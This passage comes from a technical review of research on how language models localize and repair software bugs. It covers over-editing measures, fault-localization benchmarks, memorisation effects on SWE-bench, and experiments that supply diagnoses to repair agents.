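Zhu and colleagues conclude from the review that precision accurately captures unnecessary edits. But the review can't validate precision as a measure of diagnosis, because people who inspect a finished patch don't see how the model arrived at it.

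Models might also rewrite programs because they remember published solutions. To test this, Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite the correct programs in a different style before adding bugs. A model that recited the published solution would then have to change more lines, and its precision would fall. Average precision instead rose slightly, from 73.0% to about 76%, so recitation is probably not the main cause of over-editing. But the rewriting itself may have raised precision, because code rewritten by one model may be closer to what other models would write, leaving them less to change.

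It is less clear whether the results apply to bugs that programmers make by accident. Zhu and colleagues showed experts 100 programs from their benchmark and 100 from DebugBench, and asked which bugs were natural. The experts were right 55% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. But the paper elsewhere describes DebugBench as synthetic, so the experts may have been comparing two kinds of artificial bug.

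Extra edits can introduce new bugs, whatever the reason for them. In the manual review, 39.2% of the failing patches fixed every injected bug but broke something else. Zhu and colleagues also submitted 216 passing patches to LeetCode's online judge, which runs more tests. It rejected only four, but those four had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted patches.

### Other measures of over-editing

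*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines correctness and edit size in one measure, fixₚ@k. It works like pass@k, except that a repair that passes the tests counts only if it changes at most p times as many lines as the reference fix.

On HumanEvalFix, a set of 164 Python functions with bugs that people inserted, Gemini 2.0 Flash passed the tests 90.7% of the time but made a repair of that size only 44.9% of the time. GPT-4 scored 84.5% and 52.2%, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 86.3% and 60.7%. When the prompt asked for minimal changes, Gemini's share of small, correct repairs rose to 63.8% and its pass rate rose slightly as well. GPT-4 had more trouble with Verilog, a language for designing circuits. There, the same request raised its share of small repairs from 2.3% to 22.1%, but its pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. For some models and languages, rewriting seems to be an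 easier way to get a working program. (Ke and colleagues also built edit size into a training reward.)

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) broke 400 BigCodeBench functions using fixed rules instead of a language model, for instance by replacing `<` with `<=`. Half of the functions needed only a one-token fix. In one case, a one-line change would have been enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required.

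Their main measure is the distance from the broken function to the model's repair, minus the distance from the broken function to the reference fix. The distance between two programs is the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. An excess of 0.3 means roughly that unnecessary changes amounted to 30% of the function. Unlike edit precision, the average excess covers only repairs that pass.

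They ran 50 model settings with two prompts. The plain one asked the model to fix the function, and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". These are the results for four models without extended reasoning.

| Model | Pass rate, plain | Excess, plain | Pass rate, with request | Excess, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
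| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |

The order matches the one in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, although the bugs, the measure and the research team are different. Across all 50 settings, the extra request reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points. If the models had needed to rewrite these functions to fix them, we would expect the pass rate to fall.

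Zhu, Lim and Kan also audited 100 passing repairs with a high excess to see how often the excess didn't reflect unnecessary edits. They found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. They then used GPT-5.5 to label what the model had done in 530 of the largest passing repairs. About 64% added defensive checks, 63% solved the task in a new way, and many did both. The new solutions look more like resampling than the added checks do, since a model can add a check to a program that it has diagnosed correctly.

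Qwen3-14B was also tested with several other requests. Telling it to locate the bug before fixing it cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.050 and raised the pass rate from 79.0% to 81.3%. Asking for the smallest possible patch cut the excess further, to 0.035, and raised the pass rate almost as much, to 80.8%. The two pass rates differ by only two functions out of 400, so the instruction to locate the bug may have helped mainly by encouraging a small edit.

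Real repositories have no injected bug to define the smallest fix, and the developers' own patch may contain unrelated changes. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) uses a weaker standard, 1-minimality. A patch is 1-minimal if removing any single piece makes the tests fail. Checking this takes one test run per piece, whereas finding the smallest patch could mean trying every combination of pieces. The two-line repair of `sum_to` with `range(n)` and `i + 1` is 1-minimal even though a one-line fix exists.

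Any such standard depends on the tests. If no test covers a rare input, the tests can't show whether a check for it is necessary or harmful. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a harmful check in a program that decodes messages from a tracking device. The developers' fix added one check that enough bytes remained before a read, while the model's patch added six. One of the six made the program skip the time field in some incomplete messages, so it read part of the time as the device's status and recorded the wrong position. The patch passed every test because none of them used such a message.

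## Can models find the fault when asked for it?

A model's edits are only indirect evidence that it found the fault. A more direct test is to give the model a faulty program, ask where the fault is, and compare its answer with the known location. Programmers call this task fault localization, and researchers automated it long before language models could attempt it.

### Files, functions and lines

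A model may answer with a file, a function or a line. Naming the right file in a large project rules out hundreds of others, but that file may contain dozens of functions. Naming the line comes closest to diagnosis, although it doesn't explain what is wrong there.

When a model or tool ranks locations from most to least suspicious, the usual score is top-k accuracy, the share of faults whose location is among the first k on the list. A high score is easier to get by chance in a shorter program. Five guesses always include the fault in the five-line `sum_to`, but in a 33-line program five random guesses include it about 15% of the time.

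Many faults cover several lines. If G is the set of faulty lines and P is the set that the model names, then

precision = |P ∩ G| / |P| and recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|,

where |P ∩ G| is the number of lines in both sets. Suppose lines 12 and 13 are faulty and the model names 12, 20 and 31. Its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1/3. Some studies require an exact match, P = G, which this answer fails. The set G usually comes from the reference patch, so these scores, like edit precision, can penalise a model that has a different valid fix in mind.

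### Ranking lines by the tests that run them

The classical method, spectrum-based fault localization, needs no language model. It records which lines each test executes and gives the highest scores to lines that failing tests execute and passing tests don't. One common formula, Ochiai, is

score = e_f / √((e_f + n_f)(e_f + e_p)),

where e_f is the number of failing tests that execute the line, n_f is the number of failing tests that don't, and e_p is the number of passing tests that do. The score is 1 if every failing test and no passing test executes the line.

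Two of three tests of the faulty `sum_to` fail: `sum_to(4)` returns 6 instead of 10, and `sum_to(1)` returns 0 instead of 1. The third, `sum_to(0)`, correctly returns 0. The loop body runs only in the `sum_to(4)` test.

| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total = 0` | 2 | 1 | 2/√(2·3) = 0.82 |
| `for i in range(1, n):` | 2 | 1 | 2/√(2·3) = 0.82 |
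| `total += i` | 1 | 0 | 1/√(2·1) = 0.71 |
| `return total` | 2 | 1 | 2/√(2·3) = 0.82 |

The faulty line ties for first place with two harmless ones. No formula of this kind can distinguish between lines that always run together, so the method works best in programs with many branches, where failing tests take a different path from passing ones.

### Student programs and real projects

*Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 language models with classical methods on short programs from online programming sites. It used 503 programs from each of three collections: Codeflaws (in C), ConDefects (in Java) and BugT (in C++). BugT comes from a site on a university's internal network, which should have kept it out of the models' training data. The models received the source code without the tests and had to infer what each program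 was for.

The table gives top-1 and top-5 accuracy, calculated from the number of faults that each method located.

| Method | Codeflaws | ConDefects | BugT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 20% / 58% | 62% / 81% | 57% / 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% / 56% | 58% / 80% | 49% / 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% / 48% | 29% / 58% | 26% / 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2% / 18% | 4% / 26% | 8% / 29% |
| Ochiai | 3% / 21% | 0% / 34% | 0% / 4% |

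Strong models could evidently find many faults in short programs just by reading them. They did as well on BugT as on the public collections, so they probably weren't repeating memorized answers. But the exercises are standard ones, such as printing the Fibonacci sequence, so a model could have compared the student's program with a solution it already knew.

The lead over Ochiai is less informative. On BugT, where programs average 33 lines, Ochiai's top-5 accuracy is 4%, well below the 15% expected from random guesses. This is probably because many lines had tied scores, as in `sum_to`, and the scoring placed the faulty line near the end of each tie; misleading tests are an unlikely cause. Another classical method, which makes small changes to each line and checks whether the test results change, reached 60% top-5 accuracy on ConDefects, slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

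Faults are much harder for models to find in real projects. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave four models Java files from two benchmarks. HumanEval-Java has 163 short programs with bugs people inserted, and Defects4J has 395 real bugs from open-source projects. For Defects4J, they tested the models with and without the original bug report. They asked each model every question 13 times at temperature 0. The table shows how often a single answer named exactly the right set of lines.

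| Model | HumanEval-Java | Defects4J, code only | Defects4J, with bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.9% | 4.6% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.2% | 1.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46.0% | 3.2% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 37.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% |

The middle column tests diagnosis poorly, because the model had to find a fault in a project file without knowing what had gone wrong. Adding the bug report, which gave the model that information, at least tripled every model's score. But bug reports often name the class or method involved, so some of the gain may come from copying a name instead of reasoning from the symptoms. The study had no control with a report about a different bug to rule this out.

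Exact match is also a harsh standard for real bugs. Given the bug report, Gemini had an average recall of 33% on Defects4J, compared with an exact-match rate of 17.9%. When the reference patch changed one line in a file, at least one of Gemini's ten answers matched exactly 46% of the time. This fell to 11% for two lines and zero for four or more.

On HumanEval-Java, asking GPT-4.1 mini for ten answers instead of one raised its chance of at least one exact match only from 46.0% to 51.4%. For the typical bug, it named the same lines all 13 times, whether or not they were right, so a model that repeats an answer hasn't necessarily found the fault.

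### The same fault in an altered program

A model that locates a fault by working out what the code does should still find the fault after changes that don't affect the program's behaviour. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, using ten models on 1,307 Python and Java programs of at least 50 lines.

The study's software first inserted a one-line fault into each program: an off-by-one loop, a misplaced `return`, or a swapped logical or arithmetic operator. Each model then received the faulty program with a description of what the program should do, and had to name the faulty line. The study kept a fault only if at least one model found it, to exclude cases where the description was too vague to show which line was wrong.

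Whenever a model succeeded, the software altered that program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model again, with no record of its earlier answer. It added code that never runs, replaced comments with misleading ones, gave variables misleading names or, in Java, changed the order of the functions. Some versions combined several of these changes. Applied to `sum_to`, the first three could produce this:

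```python
def sum_to(n):
    # Counts the even numbers below n
    index = 0
    if False:
        index = n - 1
    for i in range(1, n):
        index += i
    return index
```

This function returns exactly the same wrong answers as the original, and its fault is still in the loop.

On average, the models missed 78% of the faults they had found before. They found the fault again in 20% of cases after dead code was added, 26% after misleading comments were added, and 29% after variables were given misleading names. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found an off-by-one error in a program that places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. After the program's main function was renamed `howManyQueens`, its `board` was renamed `final_result`, and a misleading comment was added, the model instead identified a harmless line that stores the results as the fault.

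The 78% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because Haroon and colleagues report no control in which they asked again about the unaltered program. They selected faults that a model had found once, and some of those finds would have been lucky. If a model finds each fault with probability p, which varies between faults, its chance of finding a previously found fault again is E[p²]/E[p], even if the program is unchanged. Suppose p is 0.8 for a quarter of the faults and 0.1 for the rest. On a second try, the model would then miss 39% of the faults it had found. Models that nearly always repeat their answers, as GPT-4.1 mini did above, would miss fewer.

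A second result is harder to explain by luck. As the number of alterations in a program rose from one to eight, the share of faults that models found again fell from 43% to 29% in Python and from 16% to 9% in Java. The share missed only because a model was asked a second time should be about the same however many alterations there are, so the further decline must come from the alterations themselves.

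The decline may still have different causes. A misleading comment is false evidence about what the program should do, and it might confuse a careful human reader too. Dead code and reordered functions contain no such evidence, so their effect is a better sign that the models relied on surface features. Position seems to be one of these features. Of the faults the models located, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last. Reordering the functions may therefore make the fault harder to find by moving it further down. An experimenter could check this by shuffling the other functions while keeping the faulty one in place.

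Newer versions of Claude and Gemini improved by only one or two percentage points in this study, but the models it tested date from 2024 and 2025. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) reports that recent reasoning models correctly predict 93% to 98% of the outputs of short Python functions from the source alone, compared with 46% to 81% for earlier models. Its subtitle describes frontier models' fault localization as "at the accuracy ceiling". The 78% figure probably doesn't hold for frontier models.

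### Right answers without the code

A model may also name the right location because it has seen the bug before. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the text of a bug report from SWE-bench Verified and the name of the project, but no code and no list of files. The projects contained about 760 Python files on average. OpenAI's o3 named a file that the reference patch changed in 76% of cases, and in 70% of cases where the report contained no file paths or import statements.

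Some of this is ordinary knowledge, since Django, a popular framework for building websites, has descriptive file names, and an experienced Django programmer could often guess the right one. To check whether models remembered specific bugs, Liang and colleagues compared several sets of tasks. They found that o3 scored 69% on SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified set, 59% on newer bug reports from the same projects, and 55% on reports from seven other popular Python projects.

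Knowledge of the projects can't explain the fall from 76% to 59%, since the projects are the same. Memory of the benchmark could explain it, but so might clearer writing in the Verified tasks, because people had checked them and removed ambiguous ones. Another test gives more direct evidence of memory. Models were given only the code just before each place that the developers changed, and Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one piece of the developers' fix word for word in 31.6% of tasks. However, a very short fix could match by chance.

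These models could name the file without looking at the program, whether from memory, good guessing or both. Naming the right file on SWE-bench is therefore weak evidence that a model diagnosed the failure.

Even when a model is given code, its correct answers can come from the names of files and folders. Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to rank files, one with the first 50 lines of each file and one with only its path. With the original paths, the first version ranked a correct file first 57.0% of the time and the second 55.7%. When meaningless labels replaced the paths, the first scored 39.7% and the second 0.3%. The original benchmark scores alone would not have shown that only the first version could use code.

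They then used 193 tasks from SWE-bench Lite to test systems that could search the project and open whole files. The table shows how many times each system put a correct file first.

| System | Original paths | Meaningless paths |
|---|---|---|
| Search tools with GPT-6.1 Sol | 188 | 188 |
| Search tools with GPT-4.1 mini | 142 | 92 |
| Moatless with GPT-4o | 143 | 131 |
| Agentless with GPT-4o | 135 | 0 |

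Agentless's performance collapsed because it narrows down the folder tree before it reads any code. Moatless used the same model and lost little, because it relies more on searching the code. GPT-6.1 Sol, the only 2026 model of the four, lost nothing. It didn't need the paths, but the contents of the files had not changed, so it could still have recognised code from its training data.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the code as well as the bug report. They reworded the report, consistently renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the fault, without changing the project's behaviour. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks solved fell from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1, from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 72.8% to 66.8%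 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Renaming alone accounted for much of the loss.

The models also took many more steps. For the two whose actions the study analysed, more than 80% of the additional steps went into exploring the project rather than editing or testing. On one Django bug, an agent submitted the same patch for the familiar and disguised versions of the code, so it could find the fault without the familiar names, but it needed 217 actions instead of 37.

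Besides removing memorised cues, the disguise removes good names, which help even someone who has never seen the project. To check whether it simply made the tasks harder, the team tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. It solved 17.3% with or without the disguise. This is some evidence that familiarity caused the loss on the older tasks, but it isn't very strong, because the model solved only about 19 of the new tasks and a loss in the same proportion would have been four or five.

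A model that remembers a fix still has to find the fault. *BenchChecker* (2026) found that models sometimes recalled a patch but failed to apply it to the right code because they had the location wrong.

### Diagnosed but not repaired

*SWE-Bench 5G* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a large gap between finding faults and fixing them. The researchers tested four models on 210 real bugs in the software that runs 5G mobile networks, allowing up to five rounds of edits with error messages in between. They report that every model diagnosed more than 91% of the bugs but resolved only 10% to 30%.

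The paper doesn't define "diagnosed" or explain who judged the diagnoses. The rates appear to come from its breakdown of failures, which assigns each unsolved bug to the earliest stage that went wrong.

| Outcome | Qwen3.5-Flash | Kimi-128k | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug not diagnosed | 15 | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Edit didn't match the file's text | 75 | 84 | 57 | 35 |
| Program didn't compile | 20 | 15 | 22 | 24 |
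| Incomplete fix | 79 | 72 | 77 | 80 |
| Resolved | 21 | 21 | 42 | 63 |

Everything below the first row seems to count as diagnosed, including incomplete fixes, where the model dealt with part of the bug but missed other places where the same crash could occur. A model that finds one of three such places has only partly diagnosed the bug. The dataset records the function that contains each bug, so the team could have directly scored the locations the models named, but the paper reports no such score.

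The share of resolved bugs is also uncertain and may be too low. For 142 of the 210 bugs, the tests check the source code for expected text instead of checking how the program behaves. One looks for `GNbId != nil` in a particular file, so a model that prevented the same crash with different code would fail. The models also had to provide an exact copy, including spaces, of the code to be replaced. Copying errors blocked 84 of Kimi's patches, although the paper describes many of the ideas behind such patches as correct.

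Because of these problems, we can't use the gap between 91% and 30% to measure how often models fail to act on a diagnosis. Some failures after a correct diagnosis are real, since a misquoted line can ruin a good patch, but we can't determine how many from this study.

A stronger model shows a smaller gap. In *What File-Level Hits Hide*, GPT-6.1 Sol put a correct file first on 97% of its tasks. Working freely as a repair agent, it fixed 76% of a separate selection of 105 tasks from the same benchmark. Even this comparison overstates how well the model diagnoses faults, because a file is a broad target. After finding a correct file, smaller Qwen2.5 models in the same study chose a function that needed changing only 45% of the time. But they chose from function names and a short summary of the file, so a model that read the code might do much better.

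To measure the gap properly, researchers would have to ask a model to locate a fault and, in a separate run, to repair the same program. If it often named the right line but edited a different one, it would have an ability that it didn't use in repair. The wording of the requests would matter. Haroon and colleagues asked for "the specific line of code responsible for the error", which reveals that such a line exists. A model in a repair loop has to decide whether to look for a faulty line or replace the whole algorithm.

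The source of the programs would matter even more. The faults in these localization tests came from students, professional developers or software that inserted them, whereas in self-repair a model has to find a fault in its own program. If it wrote `range(1, n)` because it misread the task, it may misread the task the same way again and miss the fault. In a long agent run, it may also have to identify which of many earlier steps caused the failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested this on records of software engineering runs, and GPT-5.5 named the exact step where a run went wrong only 21.9% of the time.

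## Does a correct diagnosis lead to a better patch?

To test whether knowing the fault helps a model fix it, researchers can add a diagnosis to the prompt and count how many more tasks the model solves.

A higher count doesn't show that knowing the fault made the difference. Suppose a model receives the faulty `sum_to` with the note "the loop stops one number too early" and repairs it. The note identifies the fault, but it also reminds the model to check its loop bounds, which is good advice for many programs. To separate these effects, an experimenter can use mismatched feedback, in this case a real diagnosis of another program's failure, which has the same style and plausibility as the right one. (Experimenters also use random feedback to test what a model has learned from training, which comes up later.)

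Let x be the task with its faulty code, d the diagnosis of this failure, d′ the diagnosis of a different failure, and R the event that the model's patch is correct. Then

P(R | x, d) − P(R | x) = [P(R | x, d′) − P(R | x)] + [P(R | x, d) − P(R | x, d′)].

The first bracket is the effect of receiving any plausible diagnosis, including any general advice it contains. The second is the effect of knowing this particular fault, and it is zero if both diagnoses help equally. The first bracket can be negative because a wrong diagnosis can mislead a model, so the experiment also needs a condition with no diagnosis.

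### A diagnosis from passing and failing runs

Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete version of this experiment in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*. Their tool, FORECAST, compares passing and failing test runs and lists, in order, the points where the failing runs differ. It doesn't use a language model.

The worked example is a small program that evaluates expressions such as `2 * (1 - 1)`. Its subtraction method adds by mistake, so `2 - 3` gives 5 instead of −1. Two of its nine tests fail.

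FORECAST first rewrites the program so that each run leaves a detailed record: which functions it called, which conditions were true, how values compared, and where the program set and used each variable. It merges these records into a single tree of function calls. At each point in the tree, it looks for the fact that best separates the failing runs from the passing ones, using a score called the Matthews correlation coefficient:

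(tp·tn − fp·fn) / √((tp + fp)(tp + fn)(tn + fp)(tn + fn)).

Here, tp is the number of observations from failing runs in which the fact holds, and fn is the number in which it doesn't. For passing runs, the same counts are fp and tn. A score of 1 means the fact holds in every observation from a failing run and in none from a passing run.

At one point in the tree, the program parses an expression in brackets. A failing run reaches this point twice, and the condition `token == "+"` is false one of those times because the brackets contain a minus sign. The passing runs reach it three times, and the condition is never false. The score is (1·3 − 0·1)/√(1·2·3·4) = 0.61.

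If no single fact has a perfect score, FORECAST also tries pairs joined by "and" or "or". It then drops facts that score below 0.6, keeps at most ten of the rest, and puts them in the order in which they occur. In the example, 19 candidates shrink to four:

1. While the program parses the brackets, `token == "+"` is false (0.61).
2. The parsing function returns something other than `None` (0.61).
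3. The failing run calls the subtraction method from the multiplication method, which no passing run does (0.66).
4. The multiplication method uses its left operand, a variable set earlier (1.00).

The faulty line doesn't appear in this chain. A passing test, `1 - 0`, also runs that line and gets the right answer, because adding zero and subtracting zero give the same result. The third step leads to the method that contains the fault, and the agent has to work out the rest. The fourth step is unrelated to the fault, and its perfect score only reflects a difference between the few tests that multiply. Smytzek and colleagues don't claim that each step causes the next. To show that, they would have to change the program's state during a run and see whether the failure disappeared.

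### Five agents, with and without the chain

FORECAST adds its chain to the bug report and leaves the agent unchanged. Smytzek and colleagues tested it on all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, with five agents and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Neither model used extended reasoning. Each agent made one patch per task in each condition, for a total of 6,000 runs.

The chains raised the share of tasks solved from 48.5% to 70.9% with Haiku 4.5 and from 31.2% to 56.1% with Qwen3.5.

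| Agent | Haiku 4.5, no chain | Haiku 4.5, chain | Qwen3.5, no chain | Qwen3.5, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.0% | 67.0% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| SWE-agent | 53.3% | 71.3% | 23.0% | 54.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 59.7% | 70.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| RepairAgent | 44.3% | 89.3% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Agentless | 29.0% | 56.7% | 31.7% | 40.0% |

All ten gains are statistically significant. When Smytzek and colleagues repeated runs under the same conditions, the totals differed by at most 7 tasks, while the smallest gain from a run without chains to a run with them was 23. Some agents failed tasks with the chains that they had solved without them, but this happened only 48 times, while the reverse happened 758 times.

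### What happens with another task's chain

Smytzek and colleagues then changed the content of the chain, using Qwen3.5 with two of the agents. For the mismatched condition, they gave each task the chain from another task in the same project, so a Django bug received the chain for a different Django bug. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 300. The first two rows are averages over three runs.

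| Added to the bug report | mini-SWE-agent | RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 118.0 | 51.7 |
| this task's chain | 198.3 | 173.0 |
| another task's chain | 119 | 54 |
| this task's chain, shuffled | 150 | 96 |
| only the locations in the chain | 125 | 66 |
| the failing tests and their output | 150 | not run |
| the chain and the test output | 234 | not run |

A chain from another task barely helped, although it was about as long as the right one. The first bracket is therefore close to zero, and nearly all of the gain came from information about the specific failure. This is the clearest evidence so far that models can use such information.

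Given only the locations from the chain, mini-SWE-agent kept 9% of the gain and RepairAgent kept 12%. So most of the benefit came from the conditions, values and calls in the chain, which describe how the program fails. The chains also helped when they pointed to the wrong file. In 134 tasks, no step was in a file the developers changed, yet the success rate still rose by 20.7 points with Haiku 4.5 and 22.8 with Qwen3.5. The gains on the other tasks were only 3 or 4 points larger.

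Shuffling the steps lost about 60% of the gain, which is harder to explain. Smytzek and colleagues conclude that the order matters because it shows how the run develops toward the failure. They rule out one alternative explanation, that the models were responding to the words "LEADS TO" between the steps, because replacing those words with "THEN" made almost no difference. But the shuffled version was a plain list with no numbers or linking words, and there was no plain list in the correct order to compare it with, so some of the loss may come from the format.

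*CausalRepair* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave every system the location of each bug in Defects4J. It also gave DeepSeek-V3 a slice of the program containing only the statements that affected the failing result. In one bug, a search of a text buffer still finds the word "three" after it has been deleted, because the search covers the buffer's whole capacity instead of its current contents. The failing line of the test shows only that the search returned 6 instead of −1. The slice also shows the deletion and the statement that shortened the contents, `size -= len`, which together explain the failure.

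With slices, DeepSeek-V3 correctly fixed 313 bugs, compared with 157 for the model alone and 236 for the best rival system. The location was known in every case, so if the slices helped, they did more than show where the bug was. But Wu and colleagues also gave their system error messages after each failure and had it write variations on patches that passed, and the plain model had neither advantage. Their main comparison also didn't test slices from a different bug. Their result is consistent with the FORECAST result, but it comes from a much weaker test.

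### Did the tests give away the answer?

A weakness of FORECAST is that it computes its chains from the same developers' tests that decide whether a patch succeeds. Three of the agents (mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and Agentless) never saw these tests, so they could have got information from a chain about what the tests would check, which the bug report might not mention. The mismatched condition can't rule this out, because another task's chain contains no information about this task's tests.

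Smytzek and colleagues answer with the other two agents, RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover. These agents could run the developers' tests in both conditions and received a ranking of suspicious methods based on the same test runs, but still gained from the chains. RepairAgent gained the most, 45.0 points with Haiku 4.5 and 40.0 with Qwen3.5. Its limit of 40 commands per task doesn't explain its poor results without the chain, because it made most of its successful fixes early. With Haiku 4.5, only 15 of those 133 fixes came after the thirtieth command.

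This reply shows that access to the tests can't account for the whole gain, but the rest is probably smaller than RepairAgent's results suggest. Smytzek and colleagues had to adapt RepairAgent from Java to Python. Without the chains, it solved fewer tasks than mini-SWE-agent, even though it could run the deciding tests and mini-SWE-agent couldn't. An agent that used those tests better would have had less to gain. AutoCodeRover, which they rebuilt from its published description, had a stronger baseline and gained 10.3 and 20.0 points, so it is probably a better guide to how much the chains help.

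When mini-SWE-agent saw the failing tests and their output instead of a chain, it solved 150 tasks, an improvement 40% as large as the one from the chain. So information about the tests helped agents that had not seen them, but comparing the runs helped considerably more. Mini-SWE-agent solved the most tasks, 234, when it saw both the chain and the output.

The chains also taught the agents to do more than satisfy the tests. One of the researchers compared 100 successful patches with the developers' own and judged that 88 behaved the same way, while the other 12 passed the tests but missed part of what the developers intended. The researcher knew which patches came from runs with chains, so these judgments may be biased.

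FORECAST needs a failing test, which is a bigger limitation in practice. Many bug reports don't include one, and nobody has yet checked whether it works as well with tests that a model writes from the report. Computing a chain also took a median of 40 minutes, though the same chain can be used for any number of repair attempts.

### Diagnoses that another model writes

A language model can also write the diagnosis, without running any tests. In *SHERLOC* (June 2026), Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues had Qwen3-235B read each bug report in SWE-bench Verified and explore the project for up to 20 turns, using tools to search the code, open files, list folders and follow imports. The model then named the lines to change and wrote a finding with five fields. One finding concerns a Django check that wrongly rejects a valid way to sort results.

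| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Location explanation | The check on sorting flags valid lookups as errors |
| Root cause | `_check_ordering()` doesn't recognize lookups such as `isnull` |
| Solution idea | Accept either a transform or a lookup at the end of the name |
| Dependencies | None; the query itself already works |
| Testing impact | Add tests that sort by lookups such as `isnull` |

A finding like this contains more than a diagnosis, because the solution idea describes the fix.

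Tamoyan and colleagues gave the findings to five repair models in two agent frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Across the ten combinations of model and framework, the share of tasks solved rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The paper's headline figure is 5.95, but it uses the better of two results for each combination, and one of the two relies on a judge that has seen the reference patch. Five of the gains and one loss are statistically significant. The table shows the results with SWE-agent.

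| Repair model | No findings | Another task's findings | This task's findings | Findings by a model that saw the reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.8% | 33.8% | 49.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44.7% | 40.2% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 43.2% | 53.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.0% | 58.6% | 63.0% | 86.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.4% | 61.0% | 70.4% | 89.2% |

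The findings helped the weaker models. They did not improve Qwen3-Coder-480B's success rate, although they cut its token use nearly in half, and they made MiniMax-M2.5 perform worse. Without the findings, MiniMax-M2.5 edited a correct file in 89.6% of tasks. The findings named a correct file in 88.4%, so they could do little to improve its choice of where to edit.

Findings from another task lowered the success rate in nine of the ten combinations, by 5.5 points on average. MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 74.4% to 61.0%. These full results don't support the main text's description of this control as close to the baseline.

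The experiment needs a condition with no diagnosis because mismatched findings do harm. Comparing only the right findings with the mismatched ones would suggest that a correct diagnosis adds 9.9 points, more than twice the real gain. MiniMax-M2.5 would even appear to gain 9.4 points from the right findings, which actually hurt its performance.

FORECAST's mismatched chains did not cause this harm. This may be because a chain lists observations for the agent to interpret, while a SHERLOC finding contains a claimed cause and a proposed fix. An agent that follows the wrong proposal may edit the wrong code. But the two studies also used different models and agents, and Tamoyan and colleagues took the mismatched findings from any task instead of one in the same project. A fair comparison would give the same agents both kinds of diagnosis.

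### Good findings and poor ones

To measure the quality of the findings, Tamoyan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare each one with the reference patch and score its root cause, location and solution from 1 to 5. In OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 75.9% of the tasks whose findings averaged above 4, but 20.0% of those whose findings averaged 2 or less.

Most of this gap comes from differences in bug difficulty rather than from the findings. Easy bugs are simpler to both diagnose and fix, so the tasks with good findings would have had a higher success rate even without them. We can check this against the same model's results without any findings.

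| Average score of the finding | Solved without findings | Solved with findings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| below 4 | 38.5% | 31.3% |

The two groups already differed by 36 points before the model saw any findings, so the relevant evidence is how much each group changed afterward. Good findings added 5.6 points, and poor ones subtracted 7.2. These changes suggest that, for a fairly strong model, a wrong diagnosis hurts about as much as a right one helps.

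In one poor finding, Qwen3-235B blamed a Django bug on how `lookups.py` handles a certain type of object, and proposed a change there. The developers had fixed a different problem in `query.py`. The finding was detailed and plausible, but the repair failed.

An agent would do better if it could ignore findings like this, but it doesn't have the reference patch to identify them. Tamoyan and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate the findings without the patch, by comparing each one with five other analyses of the same bug. The judge with the patch had also given 4 or higher to 79% of the findings that GPT-5.2 rated that highly. The researchers have not yet tested whether filtering findings this way improves repairs.

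It is also unclear how much the explanation in a finding adds to the location. With Qwen3-Coder-30B in SWE-agent, SHERLOC's full findings raised the success rate from 44.7% to 54.0%. The rate was 51.2% with only the locations and solution idea, and 50.8% with only the locations, explanation and root cause, a difference of two tasks. No version gave the file and line numbers alone, so most of SHERLOC's gain could come from the locations, although locations alone helped little with FORECAST.

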